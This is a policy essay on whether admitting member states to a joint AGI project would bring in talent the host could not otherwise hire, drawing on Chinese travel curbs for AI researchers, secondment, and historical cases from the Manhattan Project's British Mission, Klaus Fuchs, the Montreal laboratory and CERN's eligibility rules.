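Forethought, which favours an international project, expects security to become harder as more actors take part. Belfield ranks a national project above an allied one on security for similar reasons. But Belfield's introduction lists security among the ways a joint project could improve on both company and national megaprojects. A joint project could plausibly be more secure than the companies, at least. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. At that level, a company could probably stop criminal gangs or its own employees from stealing a model. The companies have since hired more security staff, but governments have far more experience of guarding secrets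 from hostile states.

Membership could reduce some security risks and increase others. When Britain vets a British researcher who already works for the project, the project learns more about that person without giving anyone else access. That should reduce the risk, even if the vetting is imperfect. But when Britain also receives a copy of the model weights, a seat on an oversight committee and its own laboratory, spies have more people and buildings to target. MacAskill's plan would involve a good deal of this added exposure, because it would put half the project's computing power outside the United States.

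A membership agreement could let member states vet their own researchers while limiting how far secrets spread. Members could clear researchers and send them to a few guarded sites, and the project could keep the weights at even fewer. Many governments would consider this a bad deal if they got no access to the results, so the host would have to offer them something else in return for their researchers.

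The host would also have to keep the right to refuse individuals. During the Second World War, the United States relied on British assurances about Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the atomic bomb project who was spying for the Soviet Union. A second check by the host may not catch every spy, but it would require them to deceive two governments. However, if the Americans reinvestigate every researcher an ally has cleared, those researchers will wait almost as long as if their own governments had never vouched for them. A quick check of American records, with a full investigation only for those who can access the model weights or disable safeguards, would avoid most of that delay.

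## Which researchers can be reached only through their governments?

A fast security check helps recruit researchers only if they want to work for the project and are free to do so. It doesn't help recruit those who would rather stay where they are, need their government's permission to travel, already work for their government, or dislike helping one country dominate.

### Researchers who prefer to stay

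DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, surprised the American industry in January 2025 with a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, traced the 356 researchers who wrote the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 with career records, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among the researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

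Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes too far in describing DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China". Johnston and Zegart found 80 authors with some American affiliation, and these were the most cited people in the group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers.

The high rate of return is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general, because someone who left China for good and joined Google would appear in the sample only if they had also worked on a DeepSeek paper. This makes it more surprising that about 30% of the movers ended up outside China. The group that Sheehan and Zhuang followed has the opposite bias, because everyone in it started at an American institution. Johnston and Zegart also report that time spent in the United States did not predict who went back, but only 13 of the authors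 had spent five years or more there.

Some of the 145 may have wanted to leave China but failed to get a visa, so their careers there don't prove that they preferred to stay. But the reasons to leave are getting weaker. *Skilled and Mobile*, by Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences. Professional opportunities were the most common influence on where they would move, ahead of lifestyle, politics and family. An engineer at DeepSeek already has a frontier laboratory to work in. About two thirds of Chinese-trained authors at NeurIPS now stay in China, and *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that more elite AI researchers now work there than in the United States.

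Few researchers in China would move to California because Beijing had signed a treaty, but they might join the project without moving. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would stop training the largest models outside the project unless the project approved. If China joined on those terms, DeepSeek's staff could do the most advanced work only for the project or with its permission. The project might then gain a whole laboratory that no recruiter could have hired.

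However, the draft puts all the project's computing power in founding members' territory, and China would not be a founding member. DeepSeek's engineers would have to train models over a remote connection from Hangzhou, and the project's security staff would surely refuse to allow that. They would find a guarded site in South Korea or Japan much easier to accept.

### Researchers whose government restricts travel

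China has tightened control over its AI researchers' travel since early 2025. Some of these controls are in published law, but most of the evidence about AI staff in particular comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

China's travel restrictions began as advice. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were warning AI leaders to avoid the United States. GZERO Media (2025), summarising the report, notes that there was no official ban. Officials feared that travellers would reveal technical information, or that the Americans would detain them and use them as bargaining chips. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met, according to The Korea Times (2025). The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reports that DeepSeek employees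 who worked on models had to hand in their passports, though it was unclear whether the company or the state had demanded this.

The best-documented case involves Manus, a Singapore-based AI agent start-up with Chinese founders. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for about $2 billion. The Chinese authorities announced a review, noting that the company still relied on Chinese talent and technology, as Fortune (2026) reports. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter (Caixin's *China Says It Has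 No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026)).

China blocked Manus's sale to Meta in April, and Manus resumed operating independently in August, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Within days, the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to let the founders travel again (RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026)). Meta had tried to gain a talented team through an ordinary acquisition, and the Chinese government undid the deal by restricting the two founders' travel.

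The restrictions then spread to people under no investigation. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). China had long applied such rules to managers of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* lists founders, researchers and executives among those affected, but nobody outside the government seems to know how many people that includes. In September Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of that report, stresses that the requirement is not a total ban and may not apply to every family.

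The published law is narrower. In July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates it. Article 4 lets central departments stop a citizen from leaving if she has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The article's other bans last between six months and three years, but this one has no time limit. Officials must give her written reasons and tell her how to challenge the decision, unless that could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

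Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that the regulation does not let officials stop someone from leaving merely because of her job or employer, and that it does not create a new travel permit system. China's internet regulator also insisted that ordinary travellers had nothing to fear, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) argues that the regulation gives officials wider scope to bar people from leaving arbitrarily, and that it violates the international right to leave one's country.

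The regulation therefore doesn't explain the travel approvals that Bloomberg describes, since those apply to people who have broken no rule. The approvals may rest on an older law, which already let central departments stop anyone whose departure might harm national security, or on pressure through employers. An employer can prevent foreign travel by keeping an employee's passport, although Song and Guan point out that this is legally different from an exit ban and that border officers enforce only exit bans.

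Even the narrower law could apply to a researcher who wanted to join an American project. Song and Guan say companies should check for illegal technology transfers when, among other situations, an employee moves to an overseas competitor or a core team relocates. A DeepSeek engineer who described an unpublished training method in a job interview with a foreign laboratory might be committing the offence.

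For some researchers in China, a job offer from abroad is useless without Beijing's consent. The policy also affects Chinese citizens who already live in the United States. The Manus founders lived in Singapore and lost their freedom to travel only when they went to Beijing. A Chinese engineer offered a job on a secret American project might turn it down because she could reasonably worry that the same would happen to her if she visited her parents in China.

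The controls may also push some people out. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's September report, relays a warning that ambitious researchers may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. A 22-year-old who has a good degree and knows no secrets can still apply to Stanford. If she expects to need a permit for every holiday abroad once she is successful, she has a new reason to leave while she can. The host could benefit just by admitting her as a student.

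If China became a member, it could let its researchers go. The Manus case suggests that Beijing is willing to relax a travel ban once it gets what it wants. But Beijing would choose whom to release and would have a strong incentive to send people who would report back, so the United States would want to keep them away from anything important.

### Government scientists and whole teams

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has more than a hundred technical staff, who test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. An American laboratory can hire any of them who is willing to resign. People move in both directions. Geoffrey Irving, for example, left Google DeepMind to lead the institute's research. But a tester who resigns loses her team and her access to what British intelligence and defence scientists know about cyberattacks and weapons. If the project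 needs her with that team and access, it can get them only by borrowing her from the British government.

Governments already use secondment, in which an employer lends out an employee and keeps her post open. The US Defense Department has long run a programme that exchanges engineers and scientists with allied countries' defence laboratories, usually for a year or two. Each exchange depends on an agreement between the two governments, and each government keeps paying its own people. When Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test AI models together, they also planned to explore staff exchanges between their AI institutes.

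National laboratories have another kind of expertise, which is held by teams. RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute, runs Fugaku, one of the world's largest supercomputers. Keeping it working takes a team with years of shared experience of its faults. A recruiter could hire three or four of the engineers, but they would be much less useful without the rest. The Japanese government could arrange for a dozen of them to work at a project site for two years and then return to their jobs.

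Private companies can acquire whole teams without any government's help, but nobody can buy a government team. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid the company about $650 million, largely for the right to use its models. Meta tried something similar with Manus and would have succeeded if China had not intervened.

Secondment is the clearest case of hiring a researcher only through her government, but it doesn't strictly require her country to join the project. Two friendly governments can sign an exchange agreement without founding a joint project. Membership would matter more if the project were secret, because a seconded scientist cannot get a Limited Access Authorization. A membership agreement could settle in advance how many people each state would send and which secrets they could see.

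Governments would probably second few people. Britain would be reluctant to lend thirty of its hundred or so testers to a project it also wanted to check independently. Most seconded staff would also be better at testing models, protecting them or running the computers than at the hardest parts of training. Those skills are valuable, but the people who best understand how to train frontier models mostly work for companies, so governments can't second them.

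### Researchers who object to one country's dominance

Nobody seems to have asked researchers directly whether an all-American AGI project would make them as nervous as Forethought expects. The nearest evidence comes from the 2019 survey behind *Skilled and Mobile*. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports that the researchers surveyed had high trust in international and scientific organisations to develop AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses, such as logistics.

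The respondents would presumably trust an international project more than one run by the Pentagon, but they might still not want to work for it. They also answered years before joining such a project would have meant turning down a frontier laboratory's salary.

Past behaviour suggests that fewer researchers would refuse than would complain. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and around a dozen reportedly resigned over it. Google responded by letting the contract lapse, but nearly everyone who signed stayed at the company. Yao Shunyu, the Chinese researcher who left Anthropic partly over its statements about China, went to another American company. Foreigners still make up a large part of the research teams at American laboratories, even though those laboratories openly say they are trying to build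 AGI.

This evidence cannot refute Forethought's claim, which is about the future. An engineer from Toronto may be comfortable working at a private company that competes with several others, but much less comfortable if the US government merges those companies into one project a year before it expects to build superintelligence. Some of the people who then changed their minds about working there could be impossible to replace.

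Canadian membership might reassure her, depending on how much power Canada got. In Forethought's plan the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. But it would need a two-thirds majority of votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders to choose the company that builds AGI, set limits on the values the AGI learns or release its weights. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. Every founder's leaders would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. These limits on American power are real and might reassure a researcher who worried mainly about a takeover by one president, but they would not reassure one who disliked American control over the daily work.

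The reassurance also varies among researchers from countries outside the project. An Indian engineer may see little difference between an AI that Americans control and one that Americans control together with eight rich allies. But a researcher can object to American control for the world's sake rather than her own country's, and a Brazilian might prefer an international project even though Brazil has no vote in it. This is the only one of the four groups in which membership might attract citizens of countries that have not joined.

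### Could an allied government ban its citizens from joining?

Democracies could threaten to ban their citizens from American projects, as Forethought imagines, but they have less power than China to enforce such a ban. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which nearly all democracies have ratified, gives everyone the right to leave any country. Governments may restrict this right by law where necessary for national security or a few other purposes. Japan's constitution goes further and calls the freedom to move abroad inviolable.

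Several allies could still make travel difficult. German law lets officials refuse a passport to someone who would endanger the country's security or other significant interests. In 1957 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld such a refusal against Wilhelm Elfes, a politician who had criticised West German policy at meetings abroad. British ministers can withhold a passport in the public interest, a power they have mostly used against suspected terrorists and serious criminals. Using either power to stop software engineers from taking jobs abroad would go far beyond past practice, and the courts might well block it.

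Taiwan has the closest existing model of a government restricting where its researchers can go. Since 2022 it has been able to require people who do government-funded work on key technologies to get approval before they visit China. Stopping engineers from going to the United States would probably be harder, because China is a hostile neighbour, while the United States sells Taiwan most of its weapons.

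Bans on working for foreigners can be effective. In October 2022 the United States forbade its citizens and permanent residents to help make certain advanced chips in China without a licence. Within days, suppliers of chip-making equipment were pulling American staff out of Chinese factories. Most of these people had homes, families or future careers in the United States, and the government could prosecute them if they disobeyed.

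A British or German ban on working for an American project would be much weaker. Most of the people it targeted would already live in the United States, and American courts would not enforce it for a foreign government. Cancelling a British researcher's passport would make it harder for her to travel, which might keep her in the United States.

A sufficiently ruthless government can also hold talent for decades by banning exit. The Soviet Union stopped most of its scientists from emigrating, often on the ground that they knew state secrets. After it collapsed, more than 1,000 mathematicians left, nearly a tenth of the total, according to the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). No likely founding member would treat its people that way to win a better share of an AI project.

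Researchers can escape an employment ban by changing citizenship, though slowly. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC after a long career in Silicon Valley, was an American citizen when the 2022 rule took effect. The company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese again. A Briton who has just arrived in the United States would have to wait years to become American, but one who has long held a green card can apply at once. She might then also have to renounce her British citizenship, because Britain allows dual nationality and its ban would still apply to her. By threatening such people with a ban, Britain could give the project more American citizens, whom the project could clear for secret work without British help.

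Once a Chinese researcher in the United States has become a US citizen, Beijing can no longer forbid her work as one of its own citizens, but it can still punish her for it. The July regulation provides for refusing entry to foreigners on China's sanctions lists, so taking a job Beijing objects to could stop her from visiting her family in China.

Forethought argues that such threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by agreeing to an international project. That may be right if Washington already leans towards one. But a threat to withhold Dutch chip-making machines would be far more persuasive, and would not put the Dutch government in conflict with its own citizens. If an ally did ban its researchers from the project and then lifted the ban in exchange for membership, the researchers who returned would technically be added talent, but the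 project would only be recovering people it had been able to hire before the dispute.

### What a member government can deliver

Joining a project doesn't give a government the power to make anyone work on it. Canada can lift restrictions, fund a laboratory in Montreal and second its own scientists, but a professor in Montreal or a Canadian at Google can still say no. If a membership agreement promised that Canada would supply 200 researchers, Ottawa would have to recruit 200 willing people by offering them good jobs, and the project could have done much of that itself.

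China could put far more pressure on its researchers, and it has the most researchers who can't be hired without their government's consent. Yet most plans for an allied project leave China out. Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, and it also leaves Taiwan off the list to make China more likely to join later. The project would thus risk the goodwill of Taiwan, a friendly democracy, for a better chance of admitting China, whose researchers it would be very reluctant to let into its buildings.

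## What happened when earlier joint projects hired people and admitted states?

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, hired refugee scientists individually, without involving the countries they had fled. It also took in about 70 scientists whom the British government sent under an agreement with the United States. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a useful peacetime comparison because citizens of its member states have first claim on its jobs.

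### Refugees hired as individuals

Enrico Fermi left Fascist Italy in December 1938 and started work at Columbia University a few weeks later. Hans Bethe, who lost his post in Germany in 1933 because his mother came from a Jewish family, joined Cornell University in 1935. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, moved to the United States in 1938. *Atom Splitting / Atomzertrümmerung* (Poznan, 2021) lists several other Manhattan Project scientists from the former Austria-Hungary, including Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner.

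The United States could not have recruited any of these people through their home states, because by the end of 1941 Germany, Italy and Hungary had all declared war on it. But the Americans did relax their own rules. In 1940 Army intelligence advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work. Fermi was legally an enemy alien until October 1942, when the government lifted that status from Italians. Less than two months later he ran the first nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago, and he did not become an American citizen until July 1944. General Leslie Groves, who took command of the project in September 1942, wanted Szilard interned, but the Secretary of War refused to request it. Szilard stayed and became a citizen in 1943.

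In November 1946, Groves wrote to his civilian successor that he had cleared some people despite "considerable doubt" about their character, associations and loyalty. He had usually done so because their knowledge was vital, and sometimes because there had been no time to investigate them first. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), who reproduces the letter in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, guesses that Groves meant Szilard, among others, as well as some Americans.

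Chinese researchers who already live in the United States are the nearest equivalent to Fermi today. If the work were secret, they would find it harder to join than he did, because Groves could decide for himself whom to admit, while a modern project director would have to follow the rules on clearances.

### How Britain came to send its scientists

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. In March 1940 two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need about a kilogram of uranium-235. Most physicists had assumed it would take tons. The British government set up a committee to study the idea, and its reports helped persuade the Americans to take a bomb seriously. In August 1941 American officials proposed a combined project. The British, who had doubts about American security, did not take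 up the offer.

A year later the two sides' positions had reversed. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British programme, warned Churchill in July 1942 that its early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should arrange a merger while it still had something to contribute. Dennis Fakley writes in *The British Mission*, a short history based on the official British one, that when Anderson proposed the merger that August, the US Army was taking over the American project and the Americans probably no longer thought Britain had much to offer. They soon restricted what they shared, and Britain retaliated by withholding its own information and scientists.

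It is hard to say how much Britain gained by withholding them. By March 1943 James Conant, one of the American project's scientific leaders, had concluded that James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, and a few other British scientists would be useful enough to justify telling them secrets about the bomb's design. But Churchill had also been pressing Roosevelt directly, and Roosevelt decided to resume cooperation as much for the sake of the alliance as for help with the physics. The delay also did the American project some harm. By the time British experts could discuss the gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium, its builders had fixed their schedules and could no longer make major changes.

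Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. According to Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they expected work on the atomic bomb to go faster if "all available British and American brains and resources are pooled". They promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would supervise the work. Scientists in the same field would exchange information fully, but the committee would have to approve any exchange about large plants case by case.

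The agreement did not set a number of scientists or specify who would count as British. The two governments quickly worked that out as they went along. Frisch reached Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, on 13 December 1943, less than four months after the signing. The AUKUS partners, by contrast, took three years to agree on an export exemption. Wartime urgency explains much of the difference, but Roosevelt also acted without Congress, which later proved a weakness.

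### What the British Mission added

The scientists Britain sent, known as the British Mission, worked mainly at three sites. The table draws on Fakley's figures and on other histories of the mission.

| Site | Number | Length of stay | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 16 | Most left in January 1944, the last by that autumn | Advising on the gaseous diffusion plant |
| Berkeley, California | About 35 | Most stayed until the end of the war | Separating uranium with magnets |
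| Los Alamos | 19 | Most stayed until the end of the war or later | Designing the bombs |

A few people worked at more than one site, and Chadwick, who led the mission, spent most of his time in Washington. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, and Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the movement of fluids, came as consultants. The mission was tiny compared with the project, which employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak.

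The mission's members nevertheless held some important posts. At Berkeley, Mark Oliphant became the unofficial deputy of the laboratory's director, Ernest Lawrence. At Los Alamos, Frisch led the group that measured how much uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction. Peierls ran a group studying implosion, which meant squeezing a ball of plutonium with conventional explosives until it detonated. James Tuck suggested shaping those explosives like lenses so that the shock wave would arrive evenly from all sides. William Penney calculated the height at which the bombs should explode. According to Fakley, six members of the mission headed groups that included Americans.

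The participants disagreed about how much the British contribution mattered. Groves acknowledged that it was substantial but thought the United States could have managed without it. Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, called the collaboration "absolutely essential" to his division's work and thought the final weapon might have been much less efficient without it. Sabine Lee's *Crucial?* (2022) quotes a harsher judgment than Groves's from the project's official history, that Britain's technical and engineering contribution was "practically nil". Lee warns that British writers have tended to exaggerate Britain's part in joint efforts and American writers to understate it.

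Groves and Bethe may both have been right. Most of the project's money and staff went into factories that Americans designed, built and ran, and 70 visitors could not have made much difference there. At Los Alamos a few people with rare skills could matter a great deal, because the physicists there understood fission but knew little about conventional explosives, which British scientists had been studying for years. The Americans would very probably have built a bomb anyway, but perhaps later and with a worse design.

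Much of this was added talent in the strict sense. Lawrence had wanted Oliphant to join him in 1942 but got him only after the Quebec Agreement. Penney was working for the Admiralty, and William Marley, another explosives expert, for a government road research laboratory. Their employers were reluctant to let them go, and Anderson and his colleagues had to press for their release. Chadwick told London that Los Alamos wanted Taylor so badly that "anything short of kidnapping would be justified". An American recruiter could not have hired these men during the war at any salary.

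An AI project would mostly lack this advantage. In 1943 no private company could outbid a government for a nuclear physicist, because there was no commercial market for atomic bombs. The British state had also already assigned most of its physicists to war work, so it could reassign them. Governments today have no such power over AI companies' researchers, so a modern British Mission would consist mainly of civil servants and volunteers.

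The timing also weakens the analogy, or at least makes it less encouraging for the allies. Britain's scientists were most valuable in 1941, when Britain knew more than the United States, but Britain did not accept the partnership the Americans offered then. By 1943 it had to accept a junior role. Frontier AI companies in the United States are already well ahead of most allied countries, so those countries would be negotiating from a position closer to Britain's in 1943.

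### Turning refugees into British citizens

Britain sent Los Alamos scientists it had attracted from abroad as well as scientists it had trained. Seven of the 19 came from continental Europe: Frisch from Austria, Peierls and Klaus Fuchs from Germany, Egon Bretscher from Switzerland, George Placzek from what is now the Czech Republic, Joseph Rotblat from Poland and Boris Davison from Russia. These seven included four of the six group leaders Fakley lists.

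At the start of the war, British law treated German and Austrian refugees as enemy aliens. Frisch and Peierls had time to think about uranium in 1940 partly because security rules kept them out of Birmingham's secret work on radar. Lee notes that they had limited access to political circles, so they gave their memorandum to Oliphant, their head of department, who passed it to the government. Research on the bomb then became secret too, and according to Atomic Archive's biography of Frisch, he was initially left out because he was a foreigner.

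The project usually required American or British citizenship, so naturalisation solved the problem. Peierls became British in 1940 and Fuchs in 1942. William Ashworth explains in *Scientist of the Day* that Frisch had to become a British citizen to work at Los Alamos, and Trinity College Cambridge's *Otto Robert Frisch, FRS* describes him as "hurriedly made a British citizen" before he left in 1943. A man whom Britain had classed as an enemy four years earlier could therefore enter Los Alamos as an ally without the Americans changing any rule.

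A joint AI project could gain researchers in the same way. An Indian engineer may wait decades for an American green card, but Canada normally grants citizenship after three years of residence. If Canada were a member state and the project admitted all members' citizens, she could become eligible by moving there and becoming a citizen. Canada's membership would therefore be valuable for the researchers who could become Canadian as well as those who already are. This would work only if the project went by a person's current citizenship, as in 1943. Under American arms export rules, which cover every citizenship a person has ever held, Frisch would still count as a German.

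Some researchers do not want a new nationality. Rotblat refused to become British or American. He hoped to return after the war to Poland, where his wife had been trapped by the occupation and was murdered by the Nazis. According to Wellerstein, Groves worried that people like Rotblat would take knowledge of the bomb to other countries after the war. He agreed to make an exception after Chadwick intervened, but insisted on interviewing Rotblat himself. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, the historian Stan Norris cites Groves's appointment book, which shows Rotblat arriving at 8.30 one morning in February 1944 and Groves making a telephone call at 8.45. This suggests that the interview lasted at most 15 minutes and was not very thorough.

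Rotblat left in December 1944. He later said he resigned on grounds of conscience after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. His biographer Andrew Brown argues that Chadwick, the head of the British Mission, also wanted him out, because a dispute about French scientists had made every mission member without British citizenship a liability. Both explanations could be true, and Rotblat wrote that he had left personal matters out of his account. In either case, he was able to join because Chadwick vouched for him personally, and his position became much weaker when Chadwick had reason to stop.

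### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs fled from Germany to Britain in 1933, joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and began spying for the Soviet Union soon afterwards. History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, dates his security clearance to 1941. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a private researcher's very critical account of the case, argues that Fuchs started work several months before he received full clearance.

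Britain vouched for Fuchs although it could check his early life only through a hostile government, because he had spent his youth in Germany. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local police that Fuchs was a communist. This was true, but MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave the accusation little weight because it came from the Nazis, who made similar ones against many of their opponents.

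British representatives assured Groves that the security service had cleared every member of the mission before departure, and he admitted Fuchs on that basis. Norris writes that Groves clashed over some of the background checks with the British official who processed the mission's members. But Fuchs spent nearly two years at Los Alamos, where Bethe considered him one of the most valuable people in the theoretical division. In November 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission cleared him for another visit, about two weeks after a British official asked it to.

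Fuchs confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. His case is a strong reason for caution about relying on an ally's vetting of its recently naturalised citizens, the group that naturalisation would add to an AI project. It is a much weaker argument against admitting states in general. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, were Americans born in New York. Alan Nunn May, who spied in Montreal, was born in Britain.

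Britain became stricter after Fuchs. Davison, another of the mission's scientists, took over some of Fuchs's calculations at Harwell, the British nuclear research centre. Time reported that he had full clearance even though his mother lived in the Soviet Union and he wrote to her regularly. He voluntarily showed the letters to security officers. Britain checked and cleared him again after Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born colleague, fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The Cabinet later discussed Davison's case, and the government revoked his clearance and moved him to unclassified work at a university. Time's report gives no sign that he had done anything wrong.

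### The French scientists in Montreal

Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had worked on chain reactions in Paris with the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. When Germany invaded France in 1940, they escaped to Britain with most of the world's supply of heavy water, a rare liquid useful in nuclear reactors. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History lists them among five French scientists at the Montreal Laboratory, which Canada set up in late 1942 to continue British work on reactors. The others were Bertrand Goldschmidt, Pierre Auger and Jules Guéron.

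France was not a party to the Quebec Agreement, which forbade Britain and the United States to share information with third parties without each other's consent. Groves accepted the French scientists because the British insisted, but he kept them in Canada and gave them no American data. Even the laboratory as a whole received no information about plutonium or the large reactors that produced it. However, the French scientists already knew much of the important information, and some of them had discovered it.

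The trouble began after the Allies liberated Paris in August 1944. The French scientists wanted to go home and see Joliot-Curie, who was by then a known communist. Halban visited him in Paris that autumn. Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion to anything* reproduces a passage from Groves's memoir in which he recalls that his agents questioned Halban closely when he returned to London. Groves complained that France was gaining influence far beyond what its early nuclear patents justified. The British had made promises to the French about those patents, and the affair grew into a row between Britain and the United States.

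In an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Norris explains that the French scientists eventually went home against Groves's wishes and became a foundation of the French atomic programme. Kowarski supervised the country's first reactors, and France tested an atomic bomb in 1960.

Hiring French scientists without admitting France gave France a good deal of influence and no obligations, although this arrangement is supposed to avoid giving a foreign government any claim on the project. Membership could have required France to protect what its scientists had learned, in return for a share of the results. But Groves would never have trusted such a promise from a government that employed Joliot-Curie and soon put him in charge of its atomic energy commission. A joint AI project that hired Indian researchers without admitting India would face a milder version of this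 problem, because many of them could eventually return home with what they knew, and India would not have promised to protect it.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Britain expected the partnership to continue after the war. In September 1944, at Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that full collaboration on atomic energy would last beyond Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", according to a US State Department record. Roosevelt died in April 1945. When British officials raised the agreement that summer, the Americans could not find their copy, apparently because someone had misfiled it with papers about naval guns.

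Congress knew nothing about either wartime agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act barred the government from sharing secret nuclear information with any other country, including Britain. The members of the mission still at Los Alamos had to leave. Angie Piccolo (2023), in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, writes that they could no longer even read their own reports. Ernest Titterton, who had a special dispensation, was the last to go, on 12 April 1947.

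The Act had a very different effect on the refugees whom the United States had hired directly. Fermi, Bethe, Szilard and Teller had become American citizens, so they could keep working on nuclear weapons, and some did. Carson Mark, a Canadian government employee who had come to Los Alamos through the joint programme, also stayed, which suggests that the laboratory could keep a foreigner it particularly wanted. He headed the theoretical division from 1947 to 1973 and took American citizenship in the 1950s.

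The project therefore kept nearly all the researchers it had hired but lost nearly all those who came through membership. This might not matter much for a project lasting a few years, since the British scientists stayed until the bombs were finished. A joint AI project might need its people for longer, because it would have to run, protect and improve its systems after building them. The host could keep more of the members' researchers by offering them citizenship, although the member states would object.

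Britain's experience should also worry any government that plans to rely on a president's promise. A treaty approved by the Senate would be safer than the secret Quebec Agreement, but American courts would still apply a later act of Congress that contradicted it. In 1946 Britain had little that the United States still needed. A member state would do better to hold something the host still needs, such as a guarded data centre on the member's own territory.

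Exclusion also hurt the United States. In January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb. Penney led the work, and Britain tested one in October 1952. Fakley writes that Britain benefited considerably from the wartime collaboration, whatever its value to the Americans. The main gap in British knowledge was plutonium metallurgy, from which Groves had excluded the British mission. When the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that they had separately made remarkably similar discoveries. A host that admitted allied researchers to an AI project and then expelled them would likewise have trained its competitors.

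### Who can get a job at CERN?

Kowarski joined the staff of CERN in 1953, when it was still being planned as a way for European countries to build machines that none of them could afford alone. As an international organisation, CERN makes its own employment law instead of following that of Switzerland or France, where its sites are. Its *Eligibility Criteria* require job applicants to be citizens of a member state or an associate member state. Associate members pay less and have fewer rights. There are exceptions for some fellowships and summer students, and the director-general can approve others.

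According to an older CERN page, *Recruitment Policy*, CERN told applicants for staff jobs from non-member states that they were ineligible, except for a minority of research posts in physics. The director-general could approve such an applicant if nobody in the member states had the necessary skills.

India became an associate member of CERN in January 2017, after decades of working with it from outside. Indian physicists could already take part in experiments through their own universities, but CERN could employ them, however good they were, only under one of the exceptions. Since 2017 Indians have been able to apply for staff jobs.

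However, the total value of the appointments and contracts that CERN gives to an associate member's citizens each year may not exceed that country's contribution. If India paid 12 million Swiss francs and each job cost 150,000, for example, Indians could hold no more than 80 jobs. Pakistan, Lithuania, Cyprus, Latvia and Croatia have reached this limit, so CERN currently rejects applications from their citizens. India is not on that list.

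This would be a bad rule for an AI project that wanted talent. It ties the number of researchers from each country to what that country can pay, so it most restricts countries with many good researchers and little money. India could supply far more AI researchers than its contribution would probably cover, while Luxembourg could pay for more places than it could fill.

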